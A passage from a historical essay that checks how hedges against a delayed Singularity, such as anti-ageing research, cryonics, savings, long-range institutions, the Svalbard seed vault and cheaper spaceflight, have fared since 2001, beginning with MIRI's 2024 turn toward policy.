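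In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put public communication and policy ahead of research, because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. It now wanted governments to halt the most advanced AI work. Yudkowsky had told Nichols there was no time for this kind of slow political project. A movement that began in October 2001 and took twenty-five years to mature would have been ready in October 2026, before any Singularity.

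Research on ageing, the hedge Reason and Vinge both recommended, has produced better results in mice than in people. In 2009 three American laboratories found that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice even when treatment began at the equivalent of about age sixty in humans. By the mid-2020s no drug had been shown to slow ageing as a whole in people. A prominent attempt to treat arthritic knees by removing aged cells failed in a 2020 trial. Life expectancy in the United States was about 77 in 2001 and 78.4 in 2023, far short of the rescue some Extropians expected.

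This does not make the hedge a mistake, because the Singularity did not arrive in time for the oldest people alive in 2001 either. Reason later ran the website Fight Aging! and co-founded a biotechnology company in 2018. Hal Finney died of a nerve disease in 2014 at the age of 58, and a cryonics organisation preserved his body. Nobody preserved this way, under what Lorrey called an "insurance policy", has been revived, and nobody yet knows how to do it.

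Clemmensen's college and retirement savings were a better hedge. He had expected to need them in 2008 and about 2015, and no Singularity had occurred by either date.

Efforts to build long-range institutions have had mixed results. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, helped turn the mailing-list arguments into an academic subject. It closed in April 2024, after nineteen years, following years of disputes with the university. The Long Now Foundation has lasted longer and still administers the wager that Kapor and Kurzweil made in 2002.

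The clearest success was the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a project unrelated to AI that opened in the Norwegian Arctic in 2008 to keep spare copies of the world's crop seeds. In 2015, researchers who had lost access to their seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew samples from the vault to rebuild their collection. The vault's founders only needed to expect that some seed bank would eventually be lost, not to forecast that war.

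Spaceflight has also become cheaper, partly through a method Vinge had suggested. In 2008 NASA promised to buy a set number of cargo flights from private companies, which helped SpaceX develop its Falcon 9 rocket. At list prices, the Falcon 9 carries cargo to low orbit for roughly $3,000 per kilogram, compared with the $5,000 to $10,000 that Vinge quoted in 2007. This reduction is well short of the tenfold cut he wanted, and nobody has built a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth.
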